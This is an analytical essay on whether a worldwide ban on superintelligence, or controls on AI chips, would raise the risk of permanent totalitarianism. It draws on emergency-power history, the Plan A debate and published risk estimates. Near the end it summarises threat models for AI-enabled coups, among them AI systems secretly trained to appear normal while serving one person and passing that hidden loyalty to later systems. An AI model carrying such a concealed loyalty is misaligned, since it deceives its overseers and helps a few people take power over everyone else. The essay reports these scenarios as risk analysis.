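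Covid reversed the difference between autocracies and democracies. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies than in autocracies, and that a stronger rule of law went with a higher risk. One possible reason is that a stricter constitution makes more government actions unlawful. Democratic habits did not keep governments within the law when the danger was physical and shared by everyone, as it would be in most of the catastrophes Bostrom describes in his urn analogy. But most democracies lifted their pandemic restrictions, so an unlawful emergency need not become permanent.

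*Autocratization by Decree* (2020), which comes closest to measuring whether emergencies damage democracy, covers 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and reports that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. At that rate, a hypothetical 4 percent chance of eroding in an ordinary year would rise to 7 percent in a year with an emergency. Part of the gap may come from the wars, riots and recessions that lead governments to declare emergencies, since these could weaken a democracy even without special powers. Erosion here means any marked loss of democratic qualities, which can fall far short of totalitarianism.

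Some emergency powers also outlast the crisis. *Permanent Emergency*, a commentary published by Temple University, blames constitutions that describe how an emergency starts in far more detail than how it must end. France followed a common pattern. Its government declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and parliament extended it for almost two years, then wrote versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law.

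Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* cites research that found more people died in natural disasters of similar size and severity where the executive used more emergency provisions. This is the opposite of what we would expect if governments took extra powers only to save lives. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, think the most plausible explanation for their own unexpected results is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. They also found that the easier it is to call an emergency, the more basic rights suffer. Cremer and Kemp use the term "Stomp Reflex" for rulers' habit of responding to danger by reasserting control. They add that elites do panic in disasters, but that mass panic is largely a myth.

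### From one purpose to another

Cremer and Kemp's main recent example of spreading surveillance is the Patriot Act, which the US Congress passed 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They connect it to PRISM, a National Security Agency program that collected data from internet companies and that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. PRISM was based on a later law, and another program Snowden exposed is a clearer example of how a power can grow. One section of the Patriot Act let investigators demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. From 2006, a secret court accepted that the phone records of millions of ordinary Americans qualified, so a power to request particular records was used to build a database of who had called whom. The Act also provided for delayed-notice search warrants, under which people learn of a search only afterwards, and investigators came to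 use these mostly in drug cases.

Americans did not end up under a tyranny, and people the NSA did not control corrected part of the abuse. Newspapers published Snowden's documents, a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the Patriot Act did not authorize the bulk collection of phone records, and Congress ended the collection the same year. The episode supports the claim that surveillance spreads to new uses, but it counts against the claim that a faction then inevitably takes over.

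Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to a danger that could end civilization. *Democratising Risk* describes how fear of sudden war led the United States to give one person, the president, the power to launch a nuclear attack. Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up the telephone and 25 minutes later 70 million people would be dead. Elaine Scarry, a professor of English at Harvard, calls the arrangement a "thermonuclear monarchy". The government also adopted unprecedented secrecy, which in Cremer and Kemp's view did little to stop the bomb from spreading but weakened democratic control of the military. These changes have lasted for generations, far longer than any pandemic rule, though voters could still remove the president.

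### Capture, and a world with no outside

Cremer and Kemp cite the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the world wars, as an example of capture. From 1930 its chancellors governed largely through the president's emergency decrees because they lacked a majority in parliament, and Hitler inherited this practice when he became chancellor in January 1933. After an arsonist burned the parliament building the next month, his cabinet persuaded President Hindenburg to suspend civil liberties by decree, and the decree stayed in force until 1945. The drafters of the constitution's emergency clause had meant it to protect the republic. The case fits Bostrom's warning about turnkey systems, though the Nazis also had a mass party and a private army, and could not have taken control of Germany through emergency powers alone.

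Foreign armies ended that regime, and people fled to other countries while it lasted. Neither would be possible under a world government. A paper from the libertarian Cato Institute argues that even under milder misrule, people harmed by a world government could not move elsewhere, so it would lack one of the ordinary pressures on governments to behave well.

The weak point of the argument is the assumption that fear would unite the world. During the Cold War both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them at any moment, yet Bostrom observes that decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. That fear did not create a world government, or even an authority that could enforce a disarmament treaty. Caplan himself thought world government was unlikely in the near future, since countries had lately been splitting up more than merging, and expected it to emerge over centuries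 if at all. Bostrom sees surveillance by national governments advancing much faster than effective global governance.

If both of them are right, fear of catastrophe is much more likely to produce harsher governments in some countries than a single regime everywhere. Dissidents could still escape such governments, and rivals could still outcompete them. This would be less reassuring if similar surveillance spread to every major power, which would bring the world nearer to Caplan's totalitarian blocs, or if one dominant country imposed its will on the rest. Bostrom's argument does not rule out the second possibility, because a superpower able to impose emergency measures on everyone would supply the global governance he describes, with or without consent. In a 2006 paper he suggested that a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI might give one country such dominance. Caplan answered that modern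 communications would prevent any country from keeping a breakthrough to itself for long enough.

### The dispute over Bostrom's argument

Some critics accept that a black ball may exist but still reject surveillance. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* (Tabarrok, 2022) argues that other inventions can neutralize a dangerous one. For example, cheap vaccines or better protective equipment could defeat an engineered disease without anyone watching private homes. If every dangerous invention has at least one such antidote, faster and broader research shortens the time in which people are defenseless. Defenders of Bostrom reply that an antidote must also be deployed, and that a defense may have to work everywhere all the time against an attacker who may need to use a weapon only once, in one place.

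Tabarrok's more damaging objection is that a global surveillance state would have to stay in power to prevent every catastrophe, so it would suppress dissent and hold back inventions that might strengthen its rivals, even if its leaders sincerely served their original purpose. Tabarrok borrows the idea from AI safety research, where "instrumental convergence" means that an agent with almost any goal benefits from keeping power. The state would also develop some of the most dangerous technologies, since it would need AI to analyze surveillance footage and might keep nuclear weapons to deter breakaway regions. Having the power to solve a problem would not ensure that the state solved it. Governments already subsidize fossil fuels and wasteful farming within their own borders, where no foreign rival forces them to.

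Caplan's history partly supports this objection. Totalitarian regimes tend to miss approaching disasters because officials are afraid to report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But these regimes can be very effective once they take a goal seriously. The Soviet Union, for example, built an atomic bomb remarkably quickly. A regime that really feared one technology might suppress it while overlooking others.

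Cremer and Kemp doubt that the surveillance would work, because they see little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They add that the organizations creating the greatest dangers, including powerful states, the arms industry and large technology firms, often control the surveillance. A system aimed at lone fanatics would leave these organizations in charge of watching everyone else. They also fear that scholars who use thought experiments to argue for surveillance will give aspiring autocrats a justification for it.

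*Democratising Risk* calls the Panopticon Bostrom's "preferred solution", which overstates his position. His defenders say that he analyzes surveillance without recommending it overall, and that he considers constant monitoring of everyone necessary only against particular "black ball" technologies, such as a germ with which one person could kill billions. They also argue that strict controls could be limited to a few dangerous activities and end once the danger had passed. Tabarrok admitted that some of his wording was loose, but replied that temporary powers are safe only if someone can reliably take them back, and Bostrom describes no way to do this. Bostrom is partly responsible for the misreading. In a box of policy implications at the start of his paper, he writes that a general defense against easy mass destruction would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and he doesn't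 explain until many pages later that he is giving no overall verdict.

The two sides also disagree about whether people can stop developing a dangerous technology. Bostrom accepts limits on especially dangerous research but thinks a general halt to technological development is unrealistic. Surveillance and global governance appeal to him partly because they would make it safe to keep inventing. Cremer and Kemp think scholars of existential risk dismiss bans and moratoriums too quickly. They cite the 1976 convention against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed research in that field. On this view, banning a dangerous technology could remove the need to watch everyone, provided governments could enforce the ban by watching far fewer people.

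## Testing whether that argument applies to a ban on AI

In Bostrom's thought experiment, the panopticon has to cover everybody because almost anybody could build the weapon. Training a leading AI model, by contrast, takes thousands of specialized chips in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town. If governments can enforce a ban by monitoring those chips and buildings, they don't need the universal surveillance that makes Bostrom's example so alarming. Whether they can depends on how much inspectors would need to see inside the buildings and how long dangerous training will need buildings of that size.

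### The critics' case

The AI researcher Nora Belrose stated the critics' conclusion in 2023, in an online debate about pausing AI among people who all took the danger seriously. She thought governments would probably never establish a worldwide pause that worked, and argued that if they did, the global governance needed to enforce it would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. Most of her essay concerns other harms, such as damage to safety research, and she left the tyranny argument to other participants, including Matthew Barnett, who feared that a temporary pause could become indefinite. *Pause For Thought* (2023), a summary of the debate by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports that she expected hostility between countries inside and outside the pause, illegal laboratories using computing power in other countries, and enforcement that became harder every year as hardware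 became cheaper and smaller.

In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj, who played a leading role in advising the US government on export controls for AI chips, has since supplied some of the missing steps. thedavidsj argues that whoever ran a strict regime over the world's computing power would necessarily be powerful, because the controls would be severe and computing power matters so much. The post also argues that setting up such a regime while many democracies are weakening would make it more likely that politicians used it to lock in their own rule.

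thedavidsj rejects the comparison between chips and uranium, which supporters of chip controls often cite because governments have tracked uranium for decades with little effect on ordinary life. In large quantities, uranium is used mainly for bombs and electricity, and inspectors can follow the fuel from the enrichment plant to the reactor without monitoring how households use the electricity. The same chip, however, can train a forbidden model, run a hospital's software or answer a student's question, so inspectors checking whether someone is breaking the rules have to find out what that person is doing with it. After months of looking for a technical method that would expose only the dangerous uses and keep the rest private, thedavidsj concluded that there probably is none. thedavidsj still accepts some export controls, and rules that make sellers identify their buyers, but argues that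 the danger grows with the severity of the controls.

The uranium argument applies most strongly to data centers that handle many kinds of work. Inspectors can learn where chips are, how many are wired together and how much power they draw without reading anybody's files. That may be enough for a data center that only trains models. But a cloud company rents its chips to thousands of customers, and a large training run could look like ordinary use. To rule that out, inspectors would have to examine what the customers run or trust the company.

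### Watching chips instead of people

Defenders of chip controls reply that inspectors would have very few places to watch. The United Nations (2025), in a brief on verifying rules for advanced AI, noted that inspectors can measure computing power, for example by checking operations per second, memory or the connections between devices, and that only a few companies have enough of it to matter. These checks don't involve watching the public, and neither do the others the UN thought inspectors could make now or soon, which cover where chips are, how a company divides them between training new models and running existing ones, and whether it has done the required safety tests.

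The most detailed defense is of a plan somewhat milder than a ban. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters around Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence by about ten years. Companies keep developing AI under a slowly rising ceiling, and each government can check that the other is complying. Most AI chips sit in huge data centers that are hard to hide, and *Introducing Plan A* (2026), also by Alexander, gives the group's estimate that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. Even so, if there were ten million chips, the untraced 1.5 percent would be 150,000, and anyone who gathered that many H100s in one place could pass MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 operations in about two hours.

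Many readers called Plan A a global panopticon, and Alexander answered them in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). Under the plan, chip factories, the companies that buy their chips and the data centers that host them would all register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell. Data centers that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they run the code they claim to run. Eventually the chips would carry cryptographic software that would let either government halt them. Alexander guesses that the plan would raise chip prices by a few percent and move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for annoying regulation.

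Alexander's model is the American system for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register, submit to inspections and record their sales, and a month's supply still costs about $14. Doctors and patients put up with extra forms and occasional shortages, while most other people never notice the system. Alexander contrasts this with the ban on cocaine, which led to no-knock raids and stop-and-frisk searches in the United States and to cartels and paramilitaries abroad. But the same American law covers both drugs, and the same agency enforces it. Enforcement stays mild where licensed factories supply most of the market and turns harsh where small groups can produce out of sight. Chips now clearly fit the first case, because a leading chip factory costs billions of dollars and nobody can hide one, but cheaper training would move AI toward the second.

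The obvious worry is that people could train AI on private computers. Alexander points out that an H100 AI chip costs about $40,000, so a cheaper machine does not contain one, and that linking many weak chips works badly because of delays and limited memory. The largest successful "decentralized" training run has reached about 0.1 percent of the scale of the leading models, and even that run used specialized AI chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that a single leading-edge run would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could assemble in secret. Alexander expects the computing power of the world's consumer hardware to double by the mid-2030s, even without an AI-driven boom. If the world seemed on course for that, governments might cap and tax production or have manufacturers redesign their chips so that they could not train AI.

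The redesign is the least convincing part of this answer. Video games and AI training both rely on multiplying large tables of numbers, so engineers can make a chip worse at AI but cannot easily make it incapable of it. Companies also have an incentive to build chips that fall just below any legal limit. After the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's best chips in 2022, the company sold slightly weakened versions to Chinese customers until officials tightened the rules a year later. A government enforcing such a limit has to keep lowering it, and each change extends the ban to more machines.

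Alexander also compares a ban with the monitoring people already accept, which is the right comparison if only added risk counts against a ban. He writes that hardly anybody noticed in January 2026 when the Trump administration required chip makers to identify their customers, make those customers identify theirs, and send chips to outside laboratories for testing. These rules were part of a scheme to sell certain chips to China, so they cover less than Plan A would. Alexander's other examples reach further into private life. Banks have records of who sold their customers something as small as a sandwich. After a mass shooting in Canada in February, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the killer's account months earlier, and that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities. With so much monitoring already in place, chip rules would add less than the word "panopticon"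 suggests. The examples also give critics some support, because the public accepted each measure with little argument.

Supporters of a ban expect few governments to break it. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that leaders who understood that superintelligence would kill them too would have no reason to build it. This may be right about governments, but it is less reassuring about individuals, because a researcher could break the ban simply by believing that the system is safe. Bostrom worried about a handful of fanatics, but researchers who think the danger is exaggerated are common. *Pause For Thought* relays a reply from David Manheim, who favored a regulated pause, that no such treaty has yet led to global tyranny. However, arms treaties have survived failures such as North Korea's bomb, and a ban on superintelligence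 might not survive a comparable failure.

### What inspectors could read

A harder objection is that monitoring could expose what people use AI for. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique by a writer who likes parts of Plan A, argues that optical taps on the data centers' connections would give governments access to nearly all AI activity in readable form. The AI Futures Project itself expects the whole economy to run on AI. People would use it to plan businesses, design products and prepare election campaigns, and a government able to read all of that would know far more than one that only counted chips. The critic compares the arrangement to giving the government access to every file on a person's computer.

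Plan A includes a privacy safeguard, "zero data retention", under which companies would not store what consumers type. Alexander cites it as a protection that people lack today, but the critic shows how little it covers. Plan A would cap fully protected computing worldwide at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, computing with a weaker, probabilistic protection at 100 million, and computing with no protection at 100 billion. At those caps, one chip in a million would have the full protection and about one in a thousand the weaker one. Plan A would also stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anybody can download and run in private, so people who wanted more advanced AI would have to use the monitored machines.

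The critique also notes that Plan A has elaborate devices to stop a country from leaving the deal but none to stop one from dropping the privacy rules. Alexander concedes a similar weakness. Plan A would ban open-weight models and instead make companies publish their research, so that rivals in several countries could build comparable systems, but he admits that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban without the publication rule. A commenter on the critique argued more generally that for any plan that avoids concentrating power, there is a similar plan that differs only in giving more power to the people who carry it out, and that those people have every reason to choose it.

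One of Plan A's authors replied that this is an argument against every proposal. Surveillance would be worse without a deal, the author argued, because fewer companies in fewer countries would control the best AI and the public would see less of what they did. The author also conceded that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open-weight models and with a much larger share of private use. If so, a government that kept the plan's most intrusive features would be doing so by choice, since they are not essential to its purpose.

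Séb Krier, who used to work for the UK government, distrusts the institutions more than the monitoring equipment. In passages quoted in the AI Futures Project's *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, he argues that states, more often than businesses, made the horrors of the past possible, and that Plan A's inspections could reveal a government cheating on the deal but could not prevent one from abusing it. The group answers that the US government can already see into data centers if it wants to, and that the president can take over a company under the Defense Production Act or block a model's release with export controls. On this view, Plan A's monitoring would spread power, because foreign governments and the public would see what Washington can already see.

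The group's answer deals well with the fear that one government might gain a secret advantage over another, but it does much less to protect citizens from their own government. A Chinese inspector has no reason to object when American officials read Americans' messages, and an American inspector could do little to stop Chinese officials from reading Chinese citizens' messages. Standing access also removes checks that usually come with legal authority. A president who invokes an emergency law usually has to act openly, against a company that can go to court, whereas a permanent tap lets officials look without either obstacle.

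The off switch concentrates power in a different way. Either government could disable the other's chips if it accepted losing its own, but the critic finds no agreed procedure for settling disputes short of that. When the two sides disagree about a risky training method in the scenario, their presidents bargain, threaten and yell until they reach a deal. The AI Futures Project replies that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the present, and that it would gladly adopt better rules. Until somebody writes them, rivalry between Washington and Beijing would be the main limit on how either used the system, and the same goes for MIRI's draft.

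Some of these objections apply less to an outright ban. Inspectors under Plan A would look inside data centers partly because AI development would continue there, while MIRI's inspectors would mainly have to confirm that no large training run was under way. But once existing models could do much of the work of AI research, Scher and colleagues would have governments control their use too. *Introducing Plan A* notes that coding agents took over quickly in early 2026, and much of AI research consists of writing code. Inspectors enforcing a ban adopted now would therefore have a reason to examine use as well as training, and the worry about governments reading everyone's AI traffic would still apply.

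### Why enforcement would have to tighten

All of this describes the hardware and software of 2026. Governments would set a training limit in operations, but they fear what a system can do, and researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. If a dangerous system needs E operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the same system will need E / g^t operations after t years. With E at 10^26 and g at 3, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the requirement would fall by a factor of 243 in five years, to about 4 × 10^23. A system that once needed a hundred times MIRI's ceiling could then be trained below it. Reviewers could still refuse permission, since the draft requires approval for runs of 10^22 operations or more, but a developer who meant to break the rules would not apply for approval.

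The outcome depends heavily on g. The table shows how long the same run would occupy 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unregistered, at three rates. Today those 16 chips would need about 200 years. These times assume that the chips work at full speed throughout, so real times would be longer.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after five years | Time on 16 H100s after five years | Time until the run falls below 10^24 operations |
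|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3 × 10^24 | About 6 years | About 6.6 years |
| Threefold | 4 × 10^23 | About 10 months | About 4.2 years |
| Tenfold | 10^21 | About 17 hours | 2 years |

The threefold rate is an assumption, and other figures suggest both lower and higher rates. Leahy and Alfour cite a fall in GPT-2's training cost that works out to about 2.5-fold a year, including the effect of cheaper chips. Alexander says the price of using AI falls about 40-fold a year, while the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by only 30 percent. Most of the drop must therefore come from something other than cheaper chips, such as better software, smaller models or competition. Because the 40-fold figure measures the price of using a model rather than the cost of training one, it cannot simply replace 3 in the formula, but it is still a reason for governments to prepare for a rate above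 threefold.

Cheaper chips add to the pressure, because they let more people afford a training run of a given size. Recent open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train. If efficiency triples each year and chip prices fall 30 percent a year, an equivalent model would cost about $70,000 to train in five years. A small company or a determined hobbyist could pay that.

Governments could respond by lowering the limit, but at a threefold rate they would have to cut it by two-thirds every year. Inspectors would start with a few giant companies, then move on to universities, small firms, and people with expensive computers at home. In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander argues that once people can train a dangerous model on a laptop, governments must either ban or restrict ever older and weaker computers, or accept that somebody will build the AI.

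They could also slow the research, which lowers g. If restrictions halved its pace, the run in the example would take more than eight years, instead of about four, to fall below 10^24 operations. Alexander thought a short pause on large models would slow the improvement of algorithms only very slightly, so most of the delay would have to come from rules on researchers, like MIRI's bans on publishing and teaching certain work. Such rules would affect thousands of people, while a limit on home computers would affect billions. But they would also restrict what experts may say to one another, and the public needs those experts to judge whether the ban is still necessary.

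Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach to knowledge. Regulators would forbid the most dangerous research, but companies would have to publish the rest so that outsiders could check the regulators' decisions. The drawback is that any secret project could read the same publications. In the scenario, when a Chinese company finds early signs of a way for AI to learn on the job, people worry that the method would be a "huge gift" to covert developers.

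A third possibility is that the ban lapses. Alexander expected this in 2023 and called it silly to worry about world dictatorship. He argued that international treaties usually fail because nobody signs them or they do not work, and that people who dislike AI would stop supporting a ban once it interfered with their laptops or gaming computers. If he is right, the ban would collapse before it could become tyrannical, but it would also stop preventing AI catastrophe.

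Alexander's later post weakens that prediction. The public he describes in 2026 hardly noticed the new chip rules and takes bank checks for granted. People might well resist a sudden order to hand over their computers but accept a series of small, increasingly strict extensions. He also expects governments to adopt something like Plan A only when the danger is obvious. People would be frightened by then, and governments have often misused emergency powers at such times.

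### When the argument applies

The surveillance argument applies strongly to a worldwide ban that governments keep after dangerous training has become possible on machines that millions of people own. Inspectors would have to watch homes, and no country would be outside the ban. The argument also applies strongly if existing models are dangerous to use, because inspectors would need to read what people do with AI. This second danger is nearer, since it could arise well before anyone trained a dangerous system on a laptop.

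In the first years of a ban on large training runs, the argument applies weakly. As long as such runs need thousands of chips, inspectors can concentrate on factories, data centers and a few thousand specialists, and can mostly check locations, power and the size of runs without reading anyone's data. The ban would still give governments a new off switch and a good reason to extend their monitoring later. At the threefold rate, and with MIRI's ceiling, the period of easy inspection would last about four years, or about eight if governments halved the pace of research by restricting it. At a tenfold rate it would last two years. Any estimate of the risk therefore depends on how long the ban is meant to last, and MIRI's proposal allows for decades.

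A ban in one country, such as the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, could seriously harm liberty there, but the argument does not apply to it as a route to worldwide lock-in, because other countries would remain outside the ban. Nor does the argument apply to a ban that governments abandon once enforcement reaches private computers. If governments would read their citizens' AI traffic even without a ban, the argument gives no reason to prefer a future without one, because the ban would add little surveillance.

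## Estimating how a ban changes the chance of lasting totalitarianism

Very few people have tried to quantify the risk of permanent totalitarianism, and when 80,000 Hours wrote its profile of the subject, it knew of nobody whose work focused entirely on it. Existing estimates cover the overall risk, but to judge a ban on superintelligence we need to know how much the ban would change that risk. The estimates are still the place to start, because they show roughly how large the risk might be without a ban.

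### What the published estimates measure

Caplan's estimate is the best known. In 2008 he gave a 5 percent probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He admitted that this involved guesswork. His 5 percent also excludes shorter lock-ins, such as a world tyranny that collapses after six hundred years. He was writing long before today's AI, and he remarked on Econlib that of all the dangers in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, AI among them, only nuclear war gave him pause.

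80,000 Hours arrived at about 0.3 percent for roughly the next century by multiplying three guesses, each of which assumes that the one before it came true:

- 25 percent that future technology, particularly AI, makes it possible for a regime to entrench itself indefinitely;
- 25 percent that a leader or group tries to do so;
- 5 percent that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed.

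The product, 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05, is about 0.31 percent, or one in 320. Small changes to the guesses change the result a lot. Guesses of 50, 50 and 20 percent give 5 percent, which is sixteen times as high, and guesses of 10, 10 and 1 percent give 0.01 percent.

The estimate of the chance that somebody tries looks too low. The profile itself describes how Kim Il-sung, the founder of North Korea, paid for longevity research and received blood transfusions from young Koreans, and how Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions of public money on extending life. Dozens of autocrats are in power at any time, and it would be surprising if none of them tried to make his rule permanent once that was possible. Raising that factor alone to 90 percent brings the total to 1.1 percent.

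A ban's effect depends most on how it changes the chance that an attempted totalitarian takeover would succeed. 80,000 Hours puts that chance at only 5 percent, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. A ban run by a strong world authority might leave fewer governments able to resist.

The profile also describes outcomes that its calculation doesn't cover. In one, a totalitarian government entrenches itself in a single large country while other countries stay outside its control. According to the profile, this may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. Such a government would not need a decisive advantage over foreign rivals. The 0.3 percent is therefore a better estimate for a regime that dominates the world than for one that only represses its own population forever, and the chance of the latter could be a good deal higher.

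Ord's *The Precipice* does not estimate the risk of dystopia separately. It puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from "other anthropogenic risks" at about one in fifty over the next hundred years. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a post by the researcher MichaelA, that category includes dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and radical scientific experiments. Ord therefore assigned dystopias at most 2% within it. His separate one-in-ten estimate for "unaligned" AI might also cover some AI-based tyrannies, but MichaelA could not tell whether it includes systems that faithfully serve a malicious ruler. Ord writes that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low, and MichaelA thinks even that range is too narrow.

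Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, studies how a few people could use AI to seize power. He discussed this in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (2025), which The Cognitive Revolution podcast rebroadcast as *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. According to the introduction added to the rebroadcast, Davidson sees roughly a 10 percent chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next thirty years, compared with perhaps 2 percent without AI. Soldiers overthrow a government somewhere in most years, so these figures make sense only for a powerful and fairly stable country such as the United States, his main example.

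Scott Alexander gives a much larger figure for a much broader set of outcomes in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. If AI systems become too powerful for humans to stop but do not eliminate humanity, he sees a 30 percent chance that something else permanently curtails human potential. This could be a partly misaligned AI, an AI that serves a regime with abhorrent values, or an engineered disease or nuclear war along the way. He does not say how much of the 30 percent comes from AI serving such a regime.

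| Source | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | A totalitarian world government that lasts a thousand years | Next 1,000 years | 5% |
| 80,000 Hours | A regime that gains a decisive advantage and entrenches itself indefinitely | Next 100 years | 0.3% |
| Ord | An existential catastrophe from dystopia, nanotechnology or several other causes | Next 100 years | 2% |
| Davidson | An AI-enabled coup, whatever kind of government follows | 30 years from 2025 | 10% |
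| Alexander | A permanent loss of potential from a regime, a partly misaligned AI, war or disease, if AI does not eliminate humanity | No fixed period | 30% |

### Converting the estimates to one period

Most of the apparent disagreement between Caplan's estimate and the 80,000 Hours estimate comes from the time span. Caplan's 5 percent is sixteen times the 80,000 Hours figure of 0.3 percent, but it covers a thousand years instead of a hundred. If the risk is the same in every century, a chance of p over a thousand years corresponds to 1 − (1 − p)^(1/10) over a hundred. Caplan's estimate then comes to about 0.5 percent a century, which is less than twice the 80,000 Hours figure.

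The conversion assumes that every century is equally dangerous, which neither Caplan nor 80,000 Hours believes. Caplan expected a world government to take centuries to form, if it formed at all, so he presumably placed little of his 5 percent in the next hundred years. 80,000 Hours worries about technology that could arrive within decades. If half of Caplan's thousand-year risk fell in this century because of AI, the risk this century would be 2.5 percent, eight times the 80,000 Hours estimate. A constant rate would also turn Davidson's 10 percent in thirty years into about 30 percent in a century, but he expects the danger to peak when AI has become extremely powerful and institutions have not yet adapted.

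Converting the period also doesn't make the two estimates cover the same event. Caplan's regime must rule the whole world for a thousand years, while Davidson's plotters only have to take over one government, which might fall the following year. Such a coup would lead to lock-in only after further steps, and nobody has good evidence on how likely those steps are. If one coup in ten produced a totalitarian regime, and one such regime in ten went on to dominate the world for centuries, Davidson's 10 percent would imply a 0.1 percent chance of lock-in by this route. If the fractions were one in two and one in five, the chance would be 1 percent.

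Overall estimates of the risk, such as those from Caplan and 80,000 Hours, already include futures in which governments impose strict controls on dangerous technology, so they are averages over futures with and without a ban. An analyst who treats 0.3 percent as the risk without a ban, and then adds the extra risk from a ban, counts part of the danger twice.

Caplan came closest to estimating a change. He put the overall probability of lasting world totalitarianism within the next thousand years at 5 percent, and 80,000 Hours reproduces his conditional estimates in a note. His probability drops to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall over that period, and rises to 25 percent if it falls to one. These figures imply that he gave a single world government a chance of at most about 20 percent. A higher chance would push his total above 5 percent, even if partial mergers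 of countries were as safe as no mergers.

The 250-fold difference does not apply directly to a ban on AI, because a ban would not merge countries. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could set training limits for every member, but they could not write other countries' tax laws, command their police or choose their leaders. At first, such a ban would leave the world much closer to Caplan's 0.1 percent case than to his 25 percent case. It would change his estimate only if it made political unification more likely later, or if the enforcers came to dominate other governments without formally absorbing them.

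Caplan's conditional odds also do not show what would happen if someone deliberately changed the number of countries. A single world government might arise through conquest, in which case much of the danger would come from the conqueror's character. A world that united by treaty could be safer than his 25 percent estimate suggests.

### The risk that exists without a ban

Without a ban, AI could create new routes to lasting tyranny. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe several in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. Coup plotters have always needed some soldiers to join them, senior officers to stay out of the way, and officials and workers to keep the country running afterwards. All of these people can refuse. In the interview that The Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast, Davidson argues that this protection disappears once AI systems and robots can fully replace people. As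 long as AI only assists soldiers, a leader still depends on them.

In the simplest version, a head of state publicly demands that a robot army obey him personally, perhaps during an international crisis, and dismisses the generals who object. Davidson thinks this would violate the principles of the US constitution but might not be clearly illegal, since no legislature has written rules for such an army. He also points to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, which met resistance when it tried to dismiss officials whose work the state still needed. If AI could do that work, a president could replace those officials with systems loyal to him.

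Someone with access to an AI system during its development could also train it to appear normal while secretly serving a particular person. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, such systems might pass the hidden loyalty to later generations, until armies and ministries ran on them. Davidson adds that a foreign power could use the same method to arrange a coup in another country.

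Plotters might instead gain exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's. Davidson thinks the automation of AI research makes this more likely, because the leading project could go from about a thousand top researchers to the equivalent of millions and turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Such automation was a forecast in July 2025, but by early 2026 coding agents had already taken over much of the programming in AI research.

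Alexander doubts that a company could carry out such a coup, because its chief executive would need the cooperation of researchers who shape the AI's values and of security staff who ought to notice unauthorized changes. He compares this to a hospital director persuading doctors to kill his political enemies through deliberate medical errors. He finds a government coup scarier, but expects that the US public would have many chances to discover and stop it. His objection is stronger against secret plots than against a popular president who openly demands an obedient army.

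Taking over one government would also not amount to ruling the world. *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country now earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 percent. It gives no overall probability, but it still ranks the problem among the world's most pressing, partly because power could concentrate without a coup. If AI companies paid most of a government's taxes, the government would have less reason to care whether its citizens were healthy and productive. If people got their news and advice from AI systems that a few executives controlled, they might not notice how much power those executives had gained.

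A national AI project could provide the worldwide reach that a coup lacks. MIRI's research agenda describes a US project with a lead so large that Washington can stop every competing project and perhaps force other countries into an American-led regime. That would remove, without a treaty, the foreign rivals on whom Caplan's argument depends. Whoever controlled the project, legally or after a coup, would control the regime.

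The agenda aims to avoid four catastrophes: authoritarian lock-in, loss of control, misuse by malicious people, and war between great powers. It rates four strategies on each risk. For lock-in, it rates a national project "high" and the other three "mid": an international halt, today's light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. The organization behind the agenda campaigns for a halt, but it does not claim that a halt carries clearly less lock-in risk than light regulation. It does think light regulation cannot last, because governments will take a larger part in AI as its military and economic importance grows. If a national project is likely to replace light regulation, a halt compares better on lock-in risk. The ratings are the organization's judgments on a coarse scale, so they cannot show how large any difference is.

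Existing autocracies are a more familiar danger. They need no coup or lead in AI, since they could buy, copy or steal systems that others develop and use them to watch their citizens. A government can already use AI to recognize faces, follow movements and search private messages for signs of dissent. MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing models, so a ban on superintelligence would leave much of this risk in place. Because the risk exists with or without the ban, it should not count against the ban, but advocates cannot claim that a ban would remove it.

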